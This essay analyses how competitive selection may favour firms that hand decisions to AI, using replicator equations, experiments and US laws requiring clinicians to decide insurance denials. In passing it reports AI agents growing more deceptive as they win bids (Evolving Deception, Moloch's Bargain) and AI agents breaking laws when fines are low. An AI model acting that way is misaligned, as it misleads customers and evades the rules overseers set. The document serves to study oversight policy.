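# Changing which firms survive: mandates, taxes, purchasing rules, labels and protected niches against competitive pressure to delegate to AI

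## Why persuasion fails under selection, and what an intervention must change

Companies already let software decide which product to show a shopper, when to trade a share and how to route a parcel. As AI systems become more capable, firms can also hand over decisions about hiring, purchasing and investment. *Delegation* means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person used to make. A firm can use a great deal of AI and still keep *genuine oversight*, which requires a person who has the time, information and authority to change a decision, and who uses them. AI that acts without such a person is *unsupervised automation*, even if someone formally signs off on its decisions.

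People who want to keep humans in charge can try to change managers' minds with guidelines, training or public pledges. They can also change what is profitable, with a law that requires a human decision, a tax on automated work, a purchasing rule, a label or a protected market niche. The argument for going beyond persuasion is that if firms that delegate to AI outgrow firms that keep people in charge, the share of decisions made by AI will tend to rise however many managers a campaign persuades. In that case, an intervention has to change which kind of firm survives.

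### Choice and selection

Suppose that ten years from now AI systems make most decisions in some industry. One explanation is that managers chose this, one department at a time, because the AI did the job well enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control in roughly this way, as a gradual accumulation of local, often rational decisions to delegate. The other explanation is selection, in which no manager changed their mind, but the firms that delegated grew and the others shrank or closed.

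Choice and selection call for different remedies. If firms delegate by choice, better information and arguments should slow delegation, and there is some evidence that choice matters. In the experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants decided whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control over what it did. Accounting for those decisions significantly reduced, and in some cases reversed, the algorithms' potential to raise market prices. Under selection, though, the participants' caution would matter only if they were still in business some years later.

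Economists have long argued that competition can reshape an industry without anyone intending it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, so soon the only cars still moving are on that road, although no driver knew about the stations or changed course. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, the traffic pattern changes too, again without any driver changing course. Alchian argued that an economist who knows where the gasoline is can predict the traffic without knowing anything about the drivers.

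Alchian's second example is closer to the problem of delegation. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed truthfully reports that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labor per unit of capital still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm ends up using less labor. Similarly, human oversight could disappear from an industry even if every manager surveyed is sincerely committed to it.

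Delegating firms don't have to be good at what they do to survive. In Alchian's account, the firms that survive are those with positive profits, which they earn by being better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. A firm could therefore survive by using an AI system that makes mediocre decisions very cheaply.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) reviews two ways that profits turn into a larger market share. A firm that pays for its expansion out of retained earnings grows faster when it earns more, and a firm that keeps losing money eventually runs out. Investors can speed this up by moving capital toward the firms that do well. Firms also copy whatever the visibly successful ones have in common, a third process that Alchian treated as conscious adaptation. Copying is a choice, so it is not selection in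 the strict sense, but it follows profits and pushes delegation in the same direction.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied this reasoning to AI. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The paper is mainly about AI agents and the traits they might evolve, but it also applies a version of the argument to firms. In a scenario that Hendrycks labels hypothetical, human overseers first check the AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to save money, and companies that resist the trend "will simply be outcompeted".

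In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to suffer a significant competitive disadvantage and potentially become uncompetitive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related result in a mathematical model of selection among people. When failures caused by dependence on AI are rare enough, selection preserves too little human independence to keep AI under control, and this can happen without anyone deciding to give up control.

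All of this is theory, and none of these works measures whether delegating firms grow faster, or by how much. The mechanism can work in at least one simulated case, though. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found that selection changed the behavior of a population of AI agents that never learned the payment rule.

### The replicator equation

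*Fitness* is the rate at which a type of firm survives and grows relative to its rivals. Let *x* be the share of an industry that belongs to delegating firms, *a* their growth rate, and *h* the growth rate of firms with genuine oversight. The industry's average growth rate is then *m* = *xa* + (1 − *x*)*h*. The replicator equation, the standard equation of selection, is

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*a* − *m*)

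In words, a type's share grows in proportion to how far its own growth exceeds the average. Substituting for *m* gives a more useful form:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*a* − *h*)

The last bracket is the *fitness gap*. As long as both types exist, *x*(1 − *x*) is positive, so the sign of the gap alone determines whether delegation spreads or declines. Persuading managers changes *x* but not *a* or *h*.

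Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90% of firms keep genuine oversight, 10% delegate, and all are the same size. The delegating group grows faster, so the ratio of delegating to overseeing firms, which starts at 1 to 9, rises by 20% a year. Since 1.2 to the power of 12 is about 9, the two groups are level after about 12 years. After another 12, delegating firms have about 90% of the industry.

Now suppose that a campaign at the very start persuades half of the delegating firms to bring people back, and that none of them reverts. The ratio drops to 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and the groups draw level after about 16 years. Winning over half of the delegating firms would be a great success by most standards, but it would delay that point by only about four years.

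Shrinking the fitness gap delays the end state but doesn't change it. If delegating firms grow only 10% faster, they take about 23 years to reach parity. The end state changes only if overseeing firms grow faster than delegating firms. If they grow 20% faster, the delegators' share falls from 10% to about 1% over the same 12 years.

A permanent campaign could also hold delegation at 10% in this example, but it would have to convert about 15% of the remaining delegators every year, and each convert would then start losing ground to the firms that kept delegating. Persuading customers to insist on human decisions, or legislators to require them, would instead change the firms' payoffs.

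The constant gap is the least realistic part of the example. Blume and Easley report that profit-based selection works neatly in models with fixed prices and a common technology. Once prices respond, the profitability of one type of firm depends on how much capital the other types hold. The process may then never settle down, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. So the advantage of delegating could shrink as more firms do it and competition passes the savings on to customers. But it could also widen, because Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills that they think AI will soon replace. That would make competent reviewers scarcer and more expensive. The 12-year figure is therefore a calculation that assumes a constant gap, not a forecast.

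*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) uses replicator dynamics to model individuals, rather than firms, with three strategies: using no AI, using AI to complement their own skill, and using AI as a substitute for it. Both ways of using AI do better than using none, but people who use AI as a substitute can invade a population that uses it as a complement. In this model, then, a middle ground where people use AI heavily but keep doing the thinking is not stable.

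### Voluntary pacts

If persuasion worked completely and every firm in the industry signed a pledge to keep people in charge, *x*, the share of firms that delegate to AI, would be zero. The replicator equation gives no change at that point, so the pledge appears to hold.

The pact holds only until a firm enters that has not signed. A newcomer that delegates to AI and starts with 1% of the market and the same 20% advantage has about 8% after 12 years and half after about 25. The signatories will probably abandon the pact sooner, because each is losing share to a rival that does what they promised not to do, and the first to leave recovers the advantage at once. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe's more general point that competition constrains large-scale outcomes even if everyone is locally free to make non-competitive choices for a while.

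A pact could do better if its members control something that every newcomer needs, such as insurance cover, a payment network or a professional license, and refuse it to firms that delegate. Such a pact works by slowing outsiders' growth, and the members' good intentions matter mainly for getting it started. Hendrycks ends by urging corporations and nations to cooperate so thoroughly that they "extinguish competitive pressures". By this logic, that would take a pact that either has no outsiders or can slow their growth.

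### The evasion condition

So an intervention has to make genuine oversight pay better than delegation. A charge on delegation that exceeds the cost of oversight isn't enough, because firms can keep delegating and pretend to comply, for instance by hiring a reviewer who approves everything the AI proposes. Under such *nominal compliance*, the firm meets the letter of the rule while the AI still decides.

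Take three types of firm and measure each one's extra yearly costs against a firm that delegates freely in a world without the rule.

- Genuine oversight costs *c*, for the reviewers' salaries and the slower decisions.
- Open delegation pays a charge *t*, which could be a tax, a fee or the value of contracts that the firm can no longer win.
- Disguised delegation pays *e* for the disguise, plus the chance of detection *q* times the penalty *F*.

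If the three types are otherwise alike, the one with the lowest cost has the most left over to grow with, and therefore the highest fitness. Genuine oversight spreads at the expense of both rivals only if *c* is below both *t* and *e* + *qF*. We call this the *evasion condition*.

As a hypothetical example of how the condition works, let *c* = 20, *t* = 30, *e* = 2 and *F* = 100.

| Chance of detection | Genuine oversight | Open delegation | Disguised delegation | Type that wins |
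| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 2 + 10 = 12 | Disguised delegation |
| 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 2 + 20 = 22 | Genuine oversight |

Below a threshold detection rate of 18%, the rule selects for firms that are good at pretending to comply. Hendrycks similarly argues that AI agents willing to risk getting caught breaking the law whenever the fines do not exceed the profits tend to outperform agents that never break it, because they have more options.

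Once disguise is the cheapest option, raising the charge on open delegation has no further effect. At a detection rate of 0.1, the disguised firm pays 12 whether *t* is 30 or 300. Raising the charge can even make matters worse. With *t* at 10, firms delegate openly and pay, so the government collects revenue and knows how much delegation there is. If it raises *t* to 30, the same firms switch to disguise, and the government loses both the revenue and the information with no gain in oversight.

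A subsidy for firms with human reviewers runs into a similar problem, because firms whose reviewers merely rubber-stamp decisions can usually claim it too. The subsidy then helps firms with genuine oversight compete against firms that delegate openly, but not against firms that disguise their delegation. Better tools for reviewing decisions are more promising, since they lower *c* only for firms that actually review.

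Inspectors may also wrongly penalize genuine overseers, at some rate *r*. The comparison is then between *c* + *rF* and *e* + *qF*, so the penalty deters pretending only to the extent that *q* exceeds *r*. If *r* is 5%, the inspectors in this example have to catch 23% of the pretenders instead of 18%. Penalties are also limited by what a firm owns. If a court can collect at most 50, the required detection rate without wrongful penalties doubles from 18% to 36%.

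So an intervention's success depends mostly on *q*, the ability to tell a person who decides from a person who only signs. The difference is hard to observe from outside because both leave the same records. A low rate of overruling the AI could mean that the reviewer is lazy or that the AI is very good.

### Proposals from *Gradual Disempowerment*

To stop AI from accumulating excessive influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose rules that mandate human oversight for critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in specific domains, and restrict AI systems from owning assets or participating in markets. They also propose progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, both to redistribute money to people and to subsidize human participation in key sectors. Finally, they suggest strengthening cultural norms that support human agency and oppose AI that is overly autonomous or insufficiently accountable.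 By the argument above, such norms have a lasting effect only if they reach buyers, workers or lawmakers and so change what a firm earns.

They acknowledge that the measures they list often sacrifice potential value, and that the more value a measure sacrifices, the greater the incentive to circumvent it. Companies may delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". In the notation above, a costlier restriction means a larger *c*. If oversight costs 40 instead of 20, inspectors have to catch 38% of the pretenders, up from 18%.

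A rule that satisfied the evasion condition when it passed can fail it a few years later, even if the text, fines and inspectors stay the same. This is because *c* measures the cost of oversight relative to having none, so it rises whenever the AI gets faster or better, even if the reviewers' salaries don't change.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that gain from replacing people will use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion in their favor. Policy sets the charge, the penalty and the inspection budget, so the firms these are meant to restrain are likely to put pressure on all three. The measures also lose much of their effect if only some countries adopt them, because the most powerful economies could then be those where people have the least say.

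For these reasons the paper expects limits on AI influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps", though possibly important ones on the way to something more robust. That judgment seems right if the cost of oversight keeps rising and detection does not improve. It is less clearly right for a measure that makes detection cheap or gives customers a reason to pay for human decisions, because such a measure does not have to force firms to resist an ever stronger incentive to delegate. The paper also proposes estimating how far people have lost influence by tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems primarily make and how much they spend unsupervised. If regulators could collect such figures reliably, they would also raise *q*.

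### Is the fitness gap real?

The argument so far depends on firms that delegate to AI having a competitive advantage. Some critics doubt that competition favors dangerous AI, and others doubt that careless use of AI is good business.

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, accepts that many markets meet Lewontin's three conditions but denies that this is enough to predict the selfish, power-hungry AI that Hendrycks expects. Dogs also meet the conditions, and breeders have made most of them docile by controlling which ones reproduce. AI systems are so far domesticated in a similar way, because people decide which of them to develop, release and discard. Boudry's less technical essay, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), attributes the selection pressures to designers, programmers, consumers and regulators. Both pieces agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become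 very dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

This is a serious objection to Hendrycks's conclusion about the character of AI systems, but a much weaker one to the claim about firms. Even a perfectly docile AI lets a company do without reviewers, and if that is profitable, the company grows. Docility might even speed up delegation, since companies hesitate less to hand work to a system that never causes trouble.

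Their historical examples bear more directly on firms. Aviation and nuclear power both became much safer while companies competed, which Boudry and Friederich attribute to safety-minded customers, strict regulation and liability law. In their example of Pan Am, the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Selection among firms favored safety in that case. The examples therefore support the idea that an intervention can reverse the fitness gap, but they also show that one was needed. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than reactors, because reactors fail in a few well-understood ways while AI has a vast range of uses and opaque inner workings. Both differences would make it harder for an inspector to tell good oversight from bad.

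Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) challenge the fitness gap more directly in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy the way electricity and the internet did, and they hold that the companies that develop and deploy it should bear the main responsibility for preventing accidents. In many cases, they argue, "market forces will provide an adequate incentive", alongside safety regulation (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). On this view, well-controlled AI is often the better product because expensive mistakes are bad for business. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. If that is right, the fitness gap is small or even negative, and firms with genuine oversight will do well without help.

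*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes two of the premises. It argues that advanced AI will not diffuse slowly, and that control is not enough to mitigate the risk unless the AI is also aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intend. Speed matters here because slow adoption leaves time for careless firms to suffer for their mistakes before every other firm has copied them.

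Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about some industries and wrong about others, and the difference likely depends on who pays when the AI errs. A bank whose trading system makes an error can lose its own money within minutes, so it has a strong reason to keep someone watching. A health insurer whose software wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals. The patient's loss is an *externality*, a cost that a firm imposes on others without paying for it. When others bear most of the cost of errors, a firm can profit from dropping oversight even if the errors cost society far more than the reviewers did.

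## Two experiments in which only the payoffs changed

In a real industry it is hard to tell whether a new rule changed which firms survive, because prices, technology and managers' opinions change at the same time. Two experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by varying little besides what the players earn. In the first, selection happens without deliberate choice, as AI agents go bankrupt and copies of the successful ones replace them. In the second, people choose how much risk to take in a race, and there is no selection because nobody goes out of business.

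### An arithmetic market

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market of 20 AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors were free, but the agent paid 1 unit for every *token* it wrote, the unit of text by which AI companies usually bill.

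Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model write a variation on that agent's prompt. Nobody told the agents or the model that rewrote the prompts what the market paid for, that agents could go bankrupt, or how the agents had done in earlier rounds.

At the start, the average agent in the first market had an accuracy of 37% and lost about 215 units a round. The average agent in the second market wrote about 310 tokens and lost about 210 units a round. At those rates, both would go bankrupt in the fifth round. The table gives the averages over ten runs of each version.

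| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The prompts changed accordingly. Late in the first market, they included lines such as "Double-check your calculations", and late in the second, "You are a silent calculator".

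The version without payments controls for the effect of rewriting alone, since the model might make prompts a little more thorough each time. In this neutral condition, two agents left at random each round, and the new prompts came from random survivors. Accuracy rose to 67%, which suggests some drift toward careful prompts, though the change was not statistically significant with ten runs (p = 0.12). This drift can't explain the collapse in the token market, which went the other way. It could explain about half of the improvement in the market with fines, although the final 94% was significantly above 67%. The extra tokens in that market may be entirely due to drift.

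The family trees also point to selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

A payment rule can change a population without persuading anyone in it, much as the gasoline did with Alchian's travelers. It can also produce a result that no one would want. At the end, the average agent in the token market was still losing about 60 units a round, and the market continued only because the experimenters gave every newcomer another 1,000 units.

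### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although payoffs there did not depend on it. Sonnet multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy correlated with token use at *r* = 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so it comes from the model and not from the market. Biologists call these *correlated traits*, meaning that selection on one also changes the other.

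*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* examines 40 years of breeding for milk, during which the cattle's fertility declined without anyone intending it. Of the 234 genome regions that showed signs of selection, 125 contained or lay close to genes with known roles in fertility. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

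Human oversight could suffer in the same way. Suppose a regulator pays firms for every AI decision that a person signs off. The firms with the most signatures per reviewer would gain the most, but their reviewers would also spend the least time on each decision. A charge on AI usage could lead firms to cut the written explanations that a reviewer needs to disagree with the AI. In both cases, the targeted number would move as intended while oversight got worse.

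One remedy is to reward the second trait too. According to *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, breeders have selected for reproduction and health as well as milk over the last 20 years, and this has been a key factor in the rise in pregnancy rates since 2000. Better herd management also contributed.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens but did not run one. Their averages allow a rough estimate of how large the fines would have to be for careful prompts to win. The final population in the market with fines wrote 283 more tokens per answer than the one in the token market, and its accuracy was 84 percentage points higher. At 1 unit per token, the careful prompts therefore earn more only if the expected fine per error is at least 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units. If the fine is 500, someone has to catch about two-thirds of the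 errors. The estimate ignores prompts in between, some of which might earn more than either. Fines are harder to apply to oversight, because a computer can check a multiplication instantly but can't easily tell whether a reviewer thought about a decision.

### A race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of people play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players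 split the prize.

However, a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The experimenters set this maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% and left everything else the same. The table applies their payoff formulas to players who make the same choice in every round.

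| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player earns more by matching the rival's choice, and two Safe players earn far more than two Unsafe ones.

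The 340 people who completed the experiment responded much less than you would expect from these numbers. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The preregistered comparison, between 60% and 90%, showed no difference. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, and its results differed significantly from the other two, although a ninefold increase in maximum risk reduced unsafe play by only about eight percentage points.

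The best predictor of a player's move was the rival's previous move. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would also choose it more than doubled. Players' appetite for risk, measured with a gamble before the race, did not predict their moves. There is weaker support for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe play. The effect of being behind depends on what both players did in the previous round, and it is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. These findings about the course of the race are exploratory and correlational. If firms react to each other in the same way, though, a rule that restrains one competitor may also make its rivals more careful, and a single violator may undo some of the benefit.

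### What selection would add

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to see what would happen if successful strategies spread. One of its four strategies always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous move, one after opening with Safe and the other after opening with Unsafe. Players tend to switch to strategies that earn more, and occasionally switch at random.

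When payoffs strongly affect who copies whom, the model has sharp thresholds. Below a maximum risk of about 20%, Always Unsafe dominates. Between 20% and 60%, the copier that opens with Unsafe dominates instead, but nearly all play is still unsafe because it mostly plays against itself. Above 60%, the copier that opens with Safe dominates and unsafe play drops to almost nothing. In this model, raising a penalty from 20% to 50% would therefore barely reduce unsafe play, and almost all of the reduction would come from raising it further to 70%.

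The human data show no such cliff. The model fits them only with much weaker selection and more random switching. In the fitted version, a player who compares strategies has only a 62% chance, rather than a near-certain one, of adopting a strategy that earns 50 units more. People in a nine-round game probably are this noisy. Firms that face bankruptcy over many years could end up closer to the version with the cliff, but we can't tell from this experiment.

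The payoff table also complicates the case against persuasion. If everyone plays either Always Safe or Always Unsafe and the maximum risk is 60%, Always Safe earns more only once about 68% of players have adopted it. A campaign that raised the safe share from 60% to 70% could therefore have a lasting effect, because Always Safe would then earn more. At a maximum risk of 90%, Always Safe earns more with a share of just 3%.

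However, this works only if nobody exploits the safe players. The copier that opens with Unsafe finishes half a step ahead of an Always Safe player in every race, and its setback risk in a nine-round race is at most 10%. Always Safe is therefore not an equilibrium in the full model at any of the three risk levels. At the 90% risk level, the surviving strategy starts safe and retaliates.

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, found a similar threshold among 20 AI agents that did know the payoffs. The agents chose positions on a line, with a bonus for standing at a target and a rival reward that peaked 12 positions away. When the bonus exceeded the rival reward's peak, every agent ended up on the target in every run. When it was lower, most runs ended at or near the rival peak, and raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 against a peak of 8.4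 had no effect. The agents also earned a little extra for standing together, which probably made them more likely to move together. Even so, the result suggests that a subsidy for oversight may achieve little if it falls slightly short of the cost.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race against copies of themselves. The table shows how often different players chose Unsafe at each maximum risk.

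| Players | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary model, strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models responded to the level of risk, while the two GPT models hardly did. Pham and colleagues give no such breakdown for Claude Opus 5, but it played Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. The same change in payoffs can have a large effect or almost none, depending on which model a firm uses. Individual models were also much more uniform than people. Clustering the first five rounds produced eleven patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the human players, but only two appeared in Opus 5's play.

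For most of these models, the wording of the prompt mattered more than the risk. In five of them, describing the company's executive as very bold instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% changed unsafe play by at most 46 points in the five models in the table. So whoever writes an AI agent's prompt can easily make it more careful. But the arithmetic market selected on such prompts, and a firm whose cautious prompt loses money has a reason to change it.

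Pham and colleagues warn that a model can play the game without understanding it. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. That model was not one of the seven they compared with people, so the test doesn't explain the differences among those seven. But it does show that a model could fail to respond to risk because it miscalculates the payoff.

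### Perfect enforcement

Multiplying five-digit numbers and racing for £2 are toy tasks, and neither experiment includes a human overseer. Players in the race also bore the whole risk of their unsafe choices, so they had more reason to be cautious than a company that can pass some of the damage on to others.

The experimenters also set the payoffs and enforced them perfectly. Their software had every correct answer, counted every token and recorded every Unsafe move, so an agent couldn't hide its working to avoid the charge, and a player couldn't choose Unsafe and report Safe. On the evasion condition, the experiments test whether careful behavior can outcompete open carelessness, but not whether it can outcompete carelessness disguised as care.

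In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid for contracts from a client that saw only what the bidders said about themselves, which left room for deception. Each agent could rewrite its own instructions after reviewing a session. GPT-5 was not told to deceive, but as its win rate rose from 6% to 48% of bids, the share of its messages containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. These agents changed by learning individually, not by selection, but a market that copied the winners' prompts would probably have spread the same claims.

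## Laws that require a clinician to decide insurance denials

In both experiments, software enforced the payoffs without fail, whereas a law relies on inspectors, courts and whatever records companies keep. US state laws on health insurance show how a requirement for human judgment works under those conditions.

American health insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary. An insurer may check this before treatment, when a doctor asks for approval, or afterward, when the bill arrives. The industry calls these checks *utilization review*. Much of the work is comparing a request with a written coverage policy, which takes a doctor minutes and software almost no time.

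### What the states require

At least six states limit insurers' use of software to refuse care. California's rule predates the current wave of AI laws. Under section 1367.01(e) of its Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician or a health care professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California quotes this text in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), in a case against the insurer Cigna. California added rules specifically for AI in 2024 through SB 1120.

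In 2025, four more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI or on who must review denials, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). Colorado followed in June 2026 with HB26-1139, *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, barring a referendum.

| Law | Who decides a denial | What AI may do | Records and reports |
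| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, section 1367.01(e) | A licensed physician or competent health professional | Not mentioned | None in this provision |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director, case by case | Not mentioned | None |
| Maryland HB 820 | AI may not replace a health care provider's judgment | Assist, using the patient's own history | Quarterly reports on whether AI played a part in denials |
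| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis | Contribute to a denial | Disclosure that the insurer uses AI |
| Texas SB 815 | No automated system, even in part | Administrative support and fraud detection | The state may audit and inspect the tools |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | A licensed clinician, physician or other competent regulated professional | Assist with reviews and speed up approvals | Audit logs, and written disclosures to the state |

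The wording of the Texas, Colorado and Arizona laws strongly affects how easily an insurer can evade them. Texas forbids an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". Read strictly, this bars software from recommending a denial, even if a doctor then studies the whole file. That makes it harder for insurers to pass off a software denial as a doctor's decision, but it also denies a useful tool to insurers that review claims properly.

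Colorado lets AI recommend a denial, but the insurer can't issue it "solely on the output" of the system. A qualified person has to review and approve the denial, and someone has to check the plan's terms of coverage. The law does not specify how long a review must take or what the reviewer must read. An insurer could argue that a doctor who glances at a list of denials and clicks "approve" has reviewed and approved them.

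Arizona's law requires the medical director to review each denial individually and to exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on recommendations from any other source. The law doesn't mention AI, and this requirement covers any shortcut, including a lookup table. Colorado's requirements apply only to insurers that use an "artificial intelligence system", which gives an insurer a reason to argue that its software isn't one. Cigna already argues this about the software in its own case.

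### One rule for every insurer

If a proper review takes five minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour, each denial costs $12.50 to review. If only one insurer does this, its premiums have to cover an expense that its rivals avoid, and it will tend to lose customers to them. If the law requires every insurer to do it, premiums rise a little everywhere, and the gap in growth rates in the replicator equation closes without anyone having to persuade managers to pay for reviews.

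The federal court in the Cigna case made nearly the same point when it considered whether ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides California's rule. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employers' health plans, except those that regulate insurance. Judge Dale Drozd therefore asked whether the rule changes the deals that insurers and customers can make. He found that it does, because Californians can no longer accept a review without a licensed professional "in exchange for a lower premium".

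State laws that require a clinician to decide denials do not cover every employer health plan. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. ERISA exempts these plans from state insurance law, so the plan documents determine what kind of review a denial gets.

These mandates also cost less than a general requirement that humans make decisions, because they apply only to refusals. If an insurer refuses 1% of claims, a $12.50 review of each refusal adds about 12 cents to the cost of the average claim. The insurer also gains nothing by refusing a claim worth less than the review, so patients could win more small claims even if the doctors never disagree with the software.

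All of this assumes that insurers comply. A mandate makes it illegal to delegate denials to AI openly, but insurers can still do it covertly, so under the evasion condition the mandate's effect depends on detection and penalties.

### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", reviews claims after treatment by comparing the code for the treatment with the code for the patient's condition. If Cigna's coverage policy lists the pair, the company pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to one of its medical directors, who can sign off on a denial.

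In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were rejecting such claims without reading them. A former Cigna official who had helped conceive the system said the team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers had approved it. Insurance executives said similar systems existed throughout the industry.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Both figures come from ProPublica's article. If they are right, 300,000 decisions took 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over those two months. ProPublica also reported that one doctor could deny as many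 as 60,000 claims a month, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 denials would take 20 hours.

The plaintiffs allege that Cigna saved money by spending less on doctors' time and by refusing claims that it used to pay. They add that the denials carried little risk for Cigna because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal them. That figure comes from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not from Cigna's records. Some bills are probably too small to seem worth appealing. One plaintiff's first bill was $198, for an ultrasound her doctor ordered because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer.

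Cigna disputes most of this. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna also said that a doctor receives at most 50 claims at a time (Becker's, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*), whereas the plaintiffs allege batches of hundreds or thousands. Cigna says that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its claims and that most affected patients pay nothing extra, especially if they used an in-network doctor.

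In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to decide whether certain services are medically necessary. In the later *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which summarizes each side's case, Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but doesn't give another. It maintains that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also points out that ProPublica itself described PxDx as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna "had a right to deny".

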